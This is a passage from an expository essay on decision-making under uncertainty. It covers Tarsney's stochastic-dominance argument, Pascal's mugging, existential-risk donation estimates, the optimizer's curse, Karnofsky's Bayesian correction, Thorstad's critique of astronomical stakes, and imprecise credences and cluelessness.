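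## When different decision rules give the same advice

A donor choosing between charities usually has little idea how much value exists in the parts of the world her money won't affect. She doesn't know how many animals lived in the distant past, whether their lives were good, or whether anyone lives in other galaxies. This *background uncertainty* seems irrelevant to her decision, because the background is the same whichever charity she picks.

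Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that if the donor cares about the total amount of value in the world, enough background uncertainty makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominate the other. Almost every decision rule that philosophers take seriously forbids dominated choices. People who disagree about ceilings on utility, or about ignoring small probabilities, would then have to choose the same charity. Wilkinson's arguments about Egypt and the Indus Valley relied on the same effect, but he could imagine as much background uncertainty as he needed, whereas Tarsney asks how uncertain we really are.

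### Methuselah's box

Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and that he has one choice to make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 150 years, but neither option dominates the other. Tarsney thinks Methuselah may choose either.

Now suppose Methuselah also has a magic box. After he chooses, the box will produce a random number and add that many years to his total. Negative numbers stand for years of misery, which cancel out happy years. The number is as likely to be negative as positive, and its probability halves with every 6,900 years or so further from zero. These are Methuselah's chances of reaching various totals:

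| Total years | 100 years for certain | Gamble | 100 years and box | Gamble and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −10,000 | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| At least 0 | 100% | 100% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| At least 100 | 100% | 10% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| At least 1,500 | 0% | 10% | 43.5% | 43.7% |
| At least 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

With the box, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching every total, including those not in the table. In the row for 100 years, for example, the sure payoff makes the difference only if the box alone would leave him short by 100 years or less, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Winning the gamble would make up any shortfall of up to 1,500 years. A shortfall in that range has a probability of about 7%, and he wins one time in ten, so the gamble makes the difference about 0.7% of the time. Because the box's possible payoffs are so spread out,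 a shortfall of 1,400 years is nearly as likely as one of 50, so comparing these chances is almost the same as comparing expected values.

Once the box is added, Methuselah can no longer defend the cautious choice on the grounds that it guarantees him 100 happy years. That choice now guarantees him nothing, and the gamble is more likely to give him 100 years. Someone with bounded utility must therefore take the gamble, however low the bound, as long as they always prefer more happy years to fewer, even if only slightly.

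### How much uncertainty it takes

Tarsney proves two theorems about this effect, one of which gives a sufficient condition for dominance. The gamble is certain to dominate if the ratio of its expected gain to its expected loss, both measured against the sure option, is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability changes over the range of possible payoffs. Methuselah has a 10% chance of getting 1,400 more years than the sure option would give him, an expected gain of 140 years, and a 90% chance of getting 100 fewer, an expected loss of 90 years. The ratio is about 1.56. Over 1,500 years, the box's probability changes by a factor of at most 1.16, so the gamble dominates.

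If the box's numbers were only a tenth as spread out, that factor would be about 4.5, and the gamble would no longer dominate. Spreading the background out brings the factor closer to 1, so an option with a higher expected value will eventually dominate. No amount of spread will make an option with a lower expected value dominate.

The background's tails must also be exponential or heavier, meaning that over any fixed distance its probability never falls by more than some fixed factor, even among extremely good or bad totals. A normal distribution doesn't qualify, because its tails fall more and more steeply. A background with a minimum value doesn't qualify either, because the sure payoff is certain to raise the total above that minimum and the gamble isn't.

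Tarsney gives three reasons to think that our real uncertainty tapers off gradually enough:

- We have no evidence that would make us vastly more confident in one enormous total than in another that differs from it by a single unit.
- Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and so on how many beings live in it.
- If you give any credence at all to a heavy-tailed estimate, your overall estimate will have heavy tails too, because that estimate dominates the others at the extremes.

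In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational whenever no other option dominates it. In an otherwise empty world, this rule would let you prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. With a realistic background, the second option dominates the first, so the rule gives the sensible answer without any of the axioms of expected utility theory.

### Where the agreement ends

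Suppose an operation has a 50% chance of killing one person and some smaller chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two is above 25%. Suppose also that you are 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of some central figure, which is far more certain than anyone should be. With the distribution Tarsney uses, the operation dominates doing nothing once the chance of saving two is above about 25.2%.

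Now suppose the operation could save 2,000 people instead of two. Its expected value is positive if the chance of success is above 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%, which is 12 times as high. The two thresholds are now far apart because most of the expected value comes from a small chance of a large payoff.

The other theorem shows that a sufficiently small probability always has this effect. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of success can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than one in a billion. If a sure payoff raises the chance of reaching some total by more than that, the long shot can't dominate it, however large the prize.

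The *interquartile range* of the background is the width of its middle half: you think there is a 25% chance that the true figure is below this range and a 25% chance that it is above. If the prize is much larger than the range, the long shot dominates roughly when

probability of success > sure payoff ÷ interquartile range.

For common distributions, this is accurate to within a factor of about two. If the sure option saves ten lives and the range is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million.

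People can refuse Pascal's mugger if their credence in his promise is below the threshold. He can't then oblige them to pay by promising more, even if their credence doesn't fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal thought his wallet was worth one happy day. If the interquartile range for the rest of his life is 10,000 happy days, the threshold is about one in 10,000. His credence of one in 10 quadrillion is far below that, so under dominance he may pay but doesn't have to.

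The diplomat's choice is much less extreme. Suppose she could have saved 100 people as a doctor, and the interquartile range is a billion lives. Her channel might prevent a war that would kill hundreds of millions, so even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be enough for it to dominate, and her credence was one in ten thousand. If she cares only about the total, she can take the job without being a fanatic.

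### One life or a smaller risk of extinction

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, applies the threshold to charitable giving. The best public health programmes can save a life for about $3,500. A donor could instead spend that money on reducing the risk that someone will wipe out humanity by misusing biotechnology, whether by accident or on purpose. A cautious estimate of the effect goes as follows:

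1. The risk of human extinction this century is 1%. This was the median estimate of a group of forecasters with good records; a group of experts on such risks gave 6%.
2. A tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology, which makes 0.1%.
3. Spending $250 billion would reduce the risk from biotechnology by 1% of itself, and so the total risk by one in 100,000.
4. If every dollar does equally well, each one reduces the risk by 4 in 10¹⁷.
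5. A donation of $3,500 therefore reduces it by about 1.4 in 10¹³, or one in seven trillion.

If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future people, and the donation saves about 14,000 lives in expectation. But humanity might survive this century and die out in the next, or achieve much less than it could. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to put our chance of achieving most of our potential, if we survive this century, below 1%. At 1%, the donation still saves 140 lives in expectation, compared with one for the health programme.

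Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more hopeful. In 2017 he estimated that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. The last row of this table shows how wide the background's interquartile range must be for the donation to dominate saving one life:

| | Cautious estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk per dollar | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹³ |
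| Reduction for $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance of securing a vast future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Range needed | 7 × 10¹⁴ lives | 3 × 10¹¹ lives |

About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and in *Exceeding Expectations* Tarsney considers it clear that the range is at least 10⁹ lives. On that figure, Todd's estimate is too low by a factor of about 300 and the cautious one by a factor of 700,000.

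Animals make the background far more uncertain. More than 10²¹ vertebrates may have lived on Earth. If each counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a human, together they count for as much as 10¹⁷ people, and we can't say whether their lives were good or bad on the whole. A range of 7 × 10¹⁴ lives is less than 1% of that total. Tarsney's lower bound, which includes animals, puts the threshold between the two estimates. He thinks the donation probably dominates, partly because giving Todd's figure a credence of 1% would be enough to pass the threshold.

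If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism may still have to favour reducing the risk of extinction over saving a life. But they don't have to take every precaution. You might be carrying a new disease that has no symptoms yet and could kill everyone. Because of that possibility, someone who maximizes expected value might have to avoid restaurants for life and wear protective equipment to work. Tarsney thinks the reduction in risk is probably too small, compared with the sacrifice, for dominance to require this.

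### Whether the background should count

It is strange that a donor's duties could depend on how many fish lived in the Jurassic. Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. Tarsney answers with the example of Methuselah. It is easy to see why the box matters to Methuselah, and an impartial altruist is in the same position, because they should care as much about a happy year in someone else's life, wherever and whenever that person lives, as about one in their own.

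But Methuselah will live through whatever the box gives him, while the donor can't change what happened in the Jurassic. She may care about the difference she makes and not about the total value. The background value then doesn't affect her decision, and neither charity dominates the other. This seems a natural way to think about giving, but it will sometimes lead her to choose an option that gives the world a lower chance of reaching any given level of value. She can't defend that choice by saying that it is better for the world.

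Someone who cares only about their own village also has background uncertainty, though much less of it. If the interquartile range of that uncertainty is 1,000 lives, a long shot needs about a one-in-1,000 chance of success to dominate saving one person.

The argument also assumes that the total value of the world is a sum, to which each life contributes the same amount whatever else exists. Bounded utility is compatible with this, because a person can add up lives and then apply a ceiling to the total. But some people think that saving humanity matters less if the universe is already full of other civilisations, or that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. They can't simply add the value of the payoff to the value of the background. An infinite universe would also be a problem, since its total value might be infinite whatever we do. Tarsney concedes that he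 has little to say about this, but points out that expected value theory has at least as much difficulty with it.

The background must also be independent of whether the long shot succeeds. In Tarsney's Great Escape case, the physical theory that determined which spacecraft worked also determined how many other civilisations existed. Real cases may have similar links. For example, if most future people would be digital minds, the value of saving the future and the value of any digital minds that already exist elsewhere both depend on whether such minds can be conscious.

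Even if all these assumptions hold, the verdict on the $3,500 depends heavily on guesses. If an average vertebrate counts for a hundred-millionth as much as a human instead of a ten-thousandth, all the vertebrates in history count for as much as 10¹³ people. That could be enough under Todd's estimate but not under the cautious one. Any chance that the spending makes a pandemic more likely also has to be subtracted from the probability of success.

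Giving Todd's estimate a credence of 1% raises the cautious probability about 25-fold, so even a small credence in an optimistic estimate can determine the choice. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), on the blog Reflective Altruism, describes a similar move, in which a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Tarsney's threshold limits this move in one respect, because raising the estimate of an already enormous prize makes almost no difference. Only a higher probability of success, a lower sure payoff or a more uncertain background can strengthen the case for the long shot.

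A very uncertain background can also help the mugger. Suppose the interquartile range is 7 × 10¹⁴ lives, just enough for the cautious estimate. Balfour's Pascal can either buy the £2 pint or give the money to a health programme, where it would save less than a thousandth of a life. The threshold probability is then about one in 10¹⁸. Pascal's credence in the stranger's story, after allowing for later extinction, was one in 10¹⁷, which is above the threshold, so buying the pint dominates.

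Tarsney expects that some gambles that look absurd will turn out to be dominant. He would then accept that those gambles are better than they look, because the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. That is a good reason to accept the result when the probabilities are well founded, but it doesn't apply to Pascal, who made his probabilities up.

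## Evidence and estimates when results never come back

Most well-founded probabilities come from counting results. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from records of the many houses that already have. The diplomat has no record of how often secure channels have prevented wars, and nobody has a record of human extinctions. People who estimate these probabilities must use some other method, and they may never find out how far off their estimates were.

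### Popper's test and Bayes' theorem

Some people ignore any claim that nobody can test, and they sometimes cite the philosopher Karl Popper. In the 1930s Popper proposed falsifiability as what separates science from other kinds of thought. A scientific theory has to rule out something we could observe. General relativity implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse could have found that it didn't. Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, which could explain opposite actions. An Adlerian can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that another man who dies trying to save the child needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue.

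Popper thought an untestable claim could still be meaningful and true. He pointed out that people had believed in atoms for some two thousand years before anyone could test the idea. His criterion separates scientific claims from non-scientific ones, but a donor can't use it to decide how much credence to give either kind. He also didn't think that passing tests made a theory probable.

Bayes' theorem does give credences. To update on evidence, you multiply your prior odds for the claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you had given general relativity odds of 1 to 4 before the eclipse, and thought the predicted result was certain if the theory was true and had a 5% chance otherwise. The ratio is 20, so your odds rise to 5 to 1, or about 83%. If the rescue is just as likely under Adler's theory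 as under its rivals, the ratio is 1 and your credence in the theory doesn't change. Bayesians therefore value risky predictions, as Popper did, but they let an untestable claim keep its initial probability.

Evidence that fails to appear works the same way. Suppose the diplomat hears a rumour that one of the two states has built a secret missile base, and gives it a credence of 10%. Satellite photographs then show nothing. How much her credence should fall depends on what kind of base the rumour describes:

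| Rumoured base | Chance that photographs would show it | Credence after they show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In open country | 80% | 2.2% |
| Camouflaged | 30% | 7.2% |
| Undetectable | 0% | 10% |

The missing sign counts against the rumour only to the extent that the sign would be expected if the rumour were true. Failing to see an undetectable base is therefore no evidence against it, but photographs can't support its existence either. For the base in open country, the diplomat has an 8% chance of seeing it and becoming certain, and a 92% chance of seeing nothing and lowering her estimate to 2.2%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average to the 10% she started with. The same balance holds for any evidence, so anyone who would count a result as support for a claim must count its absence as at least slight evidence against the claim.

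She also can't switch to the undetectable version afterwards and keep her 10%. Suppose she had split the 10% into 8% for a base in open country and 2% for an undetectable one. After the photographs, the first falls to 1.7% and the second rises only to 2.1%, so her total credence in a base is less than 4%.

When evidence keeps arriving, a poor starting credence does little lasting harm. Suppose one person gives a claim a one in 100 chance of being true and another gives it one in a million. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is true, would bring both above 98%. Without any evidence, their credences stay about 10,000 times apart, and so do the expected values they calculate from the same stakes. Their *priors*, the credences they held before any evidence, then determine what they do.

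Anyone who acts on an untestable claim has to defend the prior. The colony ship's owners can appeal to well-tested physics, and an insurer to past fires. Others rely on general rules, such as the penalties for complexity and for great influence that Yudkowsky applied to the mugger's claim. Being unable to prove a claim false is a reason not to give it a probability of zero, but it doesn't justify any particular number above zero, whether one in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

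### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of a payoff that nobody can check also tend to be too high, even when honest and careful people make them. Suppose two charities would each save 100 lives with your money, but you don't know this, and your estimate for each is equally likely to be 90 or 110. Each estimate is right on average, but you will give to whichever charity looks better. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is 110, so the estimate you act on will average 105.

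The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It gets worse as the number of options grows. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If each charity really saves 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 lives, the best-looking of three charities will appear to save about 117 lives on average, and the best-looking of ten about 131. With 30 charities, the overestimate reaches about two standard deviations, or 40 lives, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

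Choosing the charity with the highest estimate can lead you to overestimate its value even when the options aren't equally good. Your estimate for it is at least as high as your estimate for the best charity, and its true value is no higher. So you overestimate your pick by at least as much as you overestimate the best charity. If your estimates are unbiased, your error for the best charity averages zero, so your overestimate of your pick averages at least zero.

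Clear differences between the options make the effect smaller, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised their figures after another analyst pointed out an error in their simulation. Suppose three charities truly save 80, 100 and 120 lives, again with a standard error of 20. You would pick the best one 73% of the time, and on average your choice would save about 11 fewer lives than you expected. In the original figures, this shortfall was about 4.

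The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic, but doesn't necessarily make the choice wrong. If all your estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still your best bet. But when some estimates are much rougher than others, the option that looks best can be predictably worse than its rivals, because an extreme estimate is often a sign of an unreliable method. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in a 2012 paper, which is cited in a comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions*.

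People who see their results can learn to allow for the curse. One of Gelman's readers compares it to bidding for a building contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs. A builder who keeps losing money will start to bid higher, but a donor who gives to reduce the risk of extinction gets no such feedback when an estimate is too optimistic.

The errors are also likely to be much larger than 20%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in 10. If a donor compares ten causes that are in fact equally valuable, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, Smith and Winkler's figures imply that the highest estimate will typically be about 35 times too high.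 If the usual error is a factor of 100, it will be about 1,200 times too high.

### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors multiplying several rough guesses together and acting on the result. Such a donor might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that spending the $1,000 on medical research would save two lives.

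His everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The imaginary reviews act as a prior. In Karnofsky's version for charities, the prior for an action's value is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of a particular action as *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. Bayes' theorem averages the prior's mean and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The corrected value is *X*/(1 + *s*²).

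Karnofsky assumes that the mugger's claim is so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself, so *s* = *X*. The corrected value is then *X*/(1 + *X*²):

| Estimate (*X*) | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

After the first row of the table, a promise ten times as large is worth about a tenth as much. Discounting every estimate by a fixed factor doesn't give this protection against large promises. If you give each claim a 0.01% chance of being right, an estimate of 100 is worth 0.01, the same as in the table, but an estimate of a million is worth 100 instead of the 0.000001 that Karnofsky's formula gives.

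The result depends on the error growing as fast as the promise. If the error stayed at 10 while the estimate rose to 1,000, the corrected value would be 9.9. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a mugger who can say any number he likes. It is less clearly reasonable for an estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the next billion years, since part of that estimate is based on astronomy.

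Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula mechanically, because they would have to choose a reference class for the prior. They could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do for others. He preferred to rely partly on intuition, and reported that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports serious flaws in a leading source of figures on how much good aid does per dollar, even though people could inspect the programmes those figures covered.

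A reader named David Barry showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took an estimate that treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis saves a life for $100, and assumed that a charity this cost-effective is in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

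### Heavy-tailed priors

The philosopher Toby Ord also replied under Karnofsky's post. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but thought a normal distribution was the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's. Under Karnofsky's prior, the chance that an action is worth more than 10 units is below one in 10²³. If one unit is one life saved, hardly anyone could save more than ten people. Yet by one estimate, which Tarsney cites, the agronomist Norman Borlaug's work on crops saved over a billion people from starvation.

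A *heavy-tailed* prior allows for such cases by making extreme values rare but not practically impossible. To see the difference, suppose that 99% of actions follow Karnofsky's prior and the other 1% come from a distribution 1,000 times as wide. The error is still as large as the estimate:

| Estimate | Corrected, Karnofsky's prior | Corrected, mixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
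| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4.5 |

The two priors agree about 99% of actions, but at an estimate of 1,000 their corrected values differ by a factor of about 4,500. The mixed prior still offers some protection against the mugger. A promise of a million is far outside even the wider distribution, so the corrected value falls back to about 0.01. If the prior's tails were heavy enough, the corrected value would keep rising with the promise, which is the problem with the complexity penalty in the original mugging.

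Internet companies face a similar question when they test changes to their products. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found that the best way to run such experiments depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) describes a heavy-tailed prior that shrinks small effects toward zero while allowing for a few large ones. The companies can check whether such a prior fits. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains that a company with thousands of experiments can use all of them to improve its estimate of each.

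Nobody has thousands of results from attempts to save humanity. Tarsney notes that published estimates for health and social programmes have heavy tails, which is some evidence that very effective actions exist. But large errors in the estimates would also produce heavy tails, even if the programmes themselves differed much less in effectiveness.

### How large the future is

In Tarsney's cautious calculation, a $3,500 donation reduces the risk of extinction by 1.4 in 10¹³. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years with ten billion people in each century, the donation saves 14,000 lives in expectation. Most of this figure comes from the length of the future, the part of the calculation nobody can check.

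It may seem that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the opposite is true under a range of assumptions. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If it is 20%, then people who have just escaped extinction can expect humanity to last five centuries on average, counting the present one. If it is 1%, they can expect 100. The donation is then worth far less than before:

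| Future risk | Expected lives at stake | Lives saved by $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.007 |
| 1% in every century | 10¹² | 0.14 |
| Certain survival for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | 14,000 |

A greater risk leaves more to reduce but also shortens the expected future, and these effects cancel out if the money removes a fixed share of this century's risk. Suppose that share is a tenth. Going from a risk of 1% a century to 20% makes the reduction 20 times as large and the expected future 20 times as short, so the gain is a tenth of a century's worth of lives either way. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth on average, because the next century would be just as dangerous.

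The donation can still have astronomical value if the danger is temporary. *High risk, low reward* uses the name *time of perils hypothesis* for the view that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Its proponents hope, for example, that humanity will become safer by growing wiser or settling other planets. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

Many calculations also assume that Earth's population will stay at about today's level, or that people will fill every planet they can reach. If the population instead settled at 100 million, a future of any given length would contain a hundredth as many people as in the table. Tarsney accepts that these criticisms, many of them Thorstad's, are good reasons to doubt the largest figures. Astronomical stakes tend to come from simple models in which one event this century has the same effect everywhere for millions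 of years. Adding detail usually lowers the stakes.

But the constant-risk model is simple too. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* found it absurd that even a risk of one in 10,000 per century would make survival for ten billion years practically impossible. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to surviving a billion years.

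The same reply compares two estimates of the annual risk of human extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. If you find these two rates equally credible, you should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of the two lifespans. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same expected lifespan, and that is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. Averaging the two risks first would give 0.055%, or only about 1,800 years.

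Tarsney points out that uncertainty about the stakes usually raises their expected value. If your best guess is 10¹⁷ future people, but you think 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ are equally likely, the average is about 5 × 10¹⁷. He thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils hypothesis a credence below 0.1%. If you give a billion-year future a 0.1% chance and otherwise expect a constant risk of 1% per century, the $3,500 saves about 14 lives in expectation, compared with 0.14 under constant risk alone. The donation beats saving one life for certain if your credence in the long future is above about one in 16,000.

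It is harder to say whether 0.1% is a cautious figure. A person can't give that much credence to every scenario that sounds possible, because the probabilities of more than 1,000 incompatible scenarios would add up to over 100%. Survival for a billion years covers a wide range of histories, so it deserves more credence than a detailed story like the one in Balfour's pub. But the calculation also requires that those years are well populated and that the donation is what secures them, and each added condition lowers the probability.

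Tarsney's reply also helps less with stochastic dominance, which depends mainly on the probability of success. If the probability of a vast future is 0.1% rather than his earlier 1%, the donation dominates only if the background's interquartile range is ten times as wide, about 7 × 10¹⁵ lives.

One calculation can include both Karnofsky's correction and Tarsney's reply. Suppose a project's estimated value is a million times that of a typical project, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100 either way. Suppose also that projects' true values follow a *log-normal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, and that most are within a factor of ten of the typical value. Adjusting for the estimate's likely error lowers the median to about 16 times the typical value. The remaining uncertainty then raises the average to about 130 times the typical value,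 because the high possible values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. If most projects are instead within a factor of 1,000 of the typical value, the corrected average is about 22 million times that value, more than the original estimate.

The donation might also do harm, for example if it pays for research on dangerous viruses that leads to an accident instead of a vaccine. Raising the stakes makes both possibilities more important, but it doesn't help the donor judge which is more likely.

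## Choosing without a precise probability

Karnofsky's correction and Tarsney's threshold both require a single probability that a project will succeed. A donor who can't tell whether her money is more likely to lead to a vaccine or a laboratory accident may not have one, and without it she can't calculate an expected utility to maximize. She could make up a figure, but if her evidence supports many others equally well, it seems arbitrary to let that figure decide where the money goes.

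Some philosophers think the donor should have an *imprecise credence*, a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Her beliefs then form a set of probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every claim she considers. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains the idea as a kind of neutrality. When the evidence doesn't favour any one of several functions, she keeps them all.

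*Should you go with your best guess?* describes imprecise belief as suspending judgment. This differs from being unsure which probability function is correct, because someone who thought two functions were equally likely to be correct could average them and have a single probability again.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses a case from the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) that makes this attitude look natural. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if black has a probability below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. No single probability fits both, but the choices are easy to understand if people prefer bets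 whose odds they know.

### Three rules for one project

Suppose the donor's utility is the number of lives saved. She can either save one person for certain or fund a project that changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by somewhere between −2 and +3 in a billion. A negative change makes the catastrophe more likely. If 10 billion people are at risk, the expected number of lives the project saves is between −20 and 30, depending on which of her probability functions she uses.

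Under *maximality*, she prefers one option to another only if every function in her set gives it a higher expected utility, and she may choose any option unless she prefers another one to it. The project has the higher expected utility on some of her functions and saving the one person has it on others, so she may do either. Under *maximin expected utility*, she must pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The project's lowest is −20, so she must save the one person. She could also average the two ends of the project's range, which gives 5 lives, and fund the project.

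This table shows what happens as the number of people at risk changes:

| People at risk | Expected lives saved by the project | Maximality | Maximin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −0.2 to 0.3 | Save one | Save one | Save one |
| 10 billion | −20 to 30 | Either | Save one | Project |
| 10¹⁷ | −200 million to 300 million | Either | Save one | Project |

If the donor had a single positive probability, a large enough catastrophe would always favour the project. Under maximality, she should save the one person when 100 million people are at risk, because that option has the higher expected value on all her probability functions. Above about 333 million, the project has the higher expected value on some functions but not on others. Raising the stakes further only widens the gap between them, because the possible harm increases along with the possible benefit. With 10¹⁷ people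 at risk, maximality would permit her to fund the project even if she could instead save 200 million people for certain.

If she could rule out harm, large enough stakes would settle the choice. For example, if her range were +1 to +3 in a billion, maximality would require her to fund the project once more than a billion people were at risk.

Pascal can use the same reasoning against the mugger. Suppose some of Pascal's probability functions make it more likely that paying will lose him a vast reward than that it will bring him one. Maximality then permits him to keep his wallet, however large the promised reward, though it also permits him to pay. He no longer has to show that the possibilities for and against paying balance exactly, as he did with precise probabilities.

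The other two rules give more definite guidance, but each has a drawback. Maximin judges each option only by the most pessimistic probability function, and Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Averaging the ends of the range gives them equal weight, but the donor adopted a range because she couldn't tell from her evidence how to weigh the possibilities.

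### Simple and complex cluelessness

The range includes harm because acts have many effects that nobody foresees, even though most people who try to prevent disasters have some reason to expect that they will help. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this problem, called *cluelessness*, to argue against consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) summarises the argument, many acts affect who will be born, and the results we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen repeats a priest's story that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

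Greaves shows that even a small kindness can have effects that don't fade with time. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and everyone either of you meets afterwards. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and that child will affect many other people.

The hidden effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. So the hidden effects will probably determine whether helping the old lady turns out for the best.

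But Greaves argues that they make no difference to the expected value. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, through an exactly parallel chain of events. You have no reason to think one story more likely than the other, so you should give them the same credence. Greaves calls this the simple problem and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman would reject the equal credences. These credences rely on the principle that possibilities are equally likely if we have no evidence favouring any of them, and that principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves agrees the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks it clearly works for pairs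 of matching stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

In a complex case, you have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be better, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving bednets to protect children from malaria. If more children survive, the population may grow, but it may also shrink, because parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. A larger population could damage the environment, or it could produce more inventions. If foreigners pay for health care, citizens may put less pressure on their own governments to provide it.

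These considerations don't come in matching pairs, so we can't cancel them by appealing to symmetry. The diplomat has the same difficulty. Her channel could calm a crisis, but it could also encourage leaders to take more risks because they trust it to get them out of trouble.

Greaves points out that people face equally unclear reasons when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and that most of them aren't especially bothered. Perhaps donors worry too much, or perhaps their unease has another source. She thinks maximality doesn't explain this unease well, because someone who is permitted to choose either option can simply pick one. She suggests that it may instead be indeterminate whether each option is permissible.

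### Bednets and Batman

Mogensen compares bednets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. One boy spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that spending between $757 and $3,197 on bednets does as much good as saving a young child's life.

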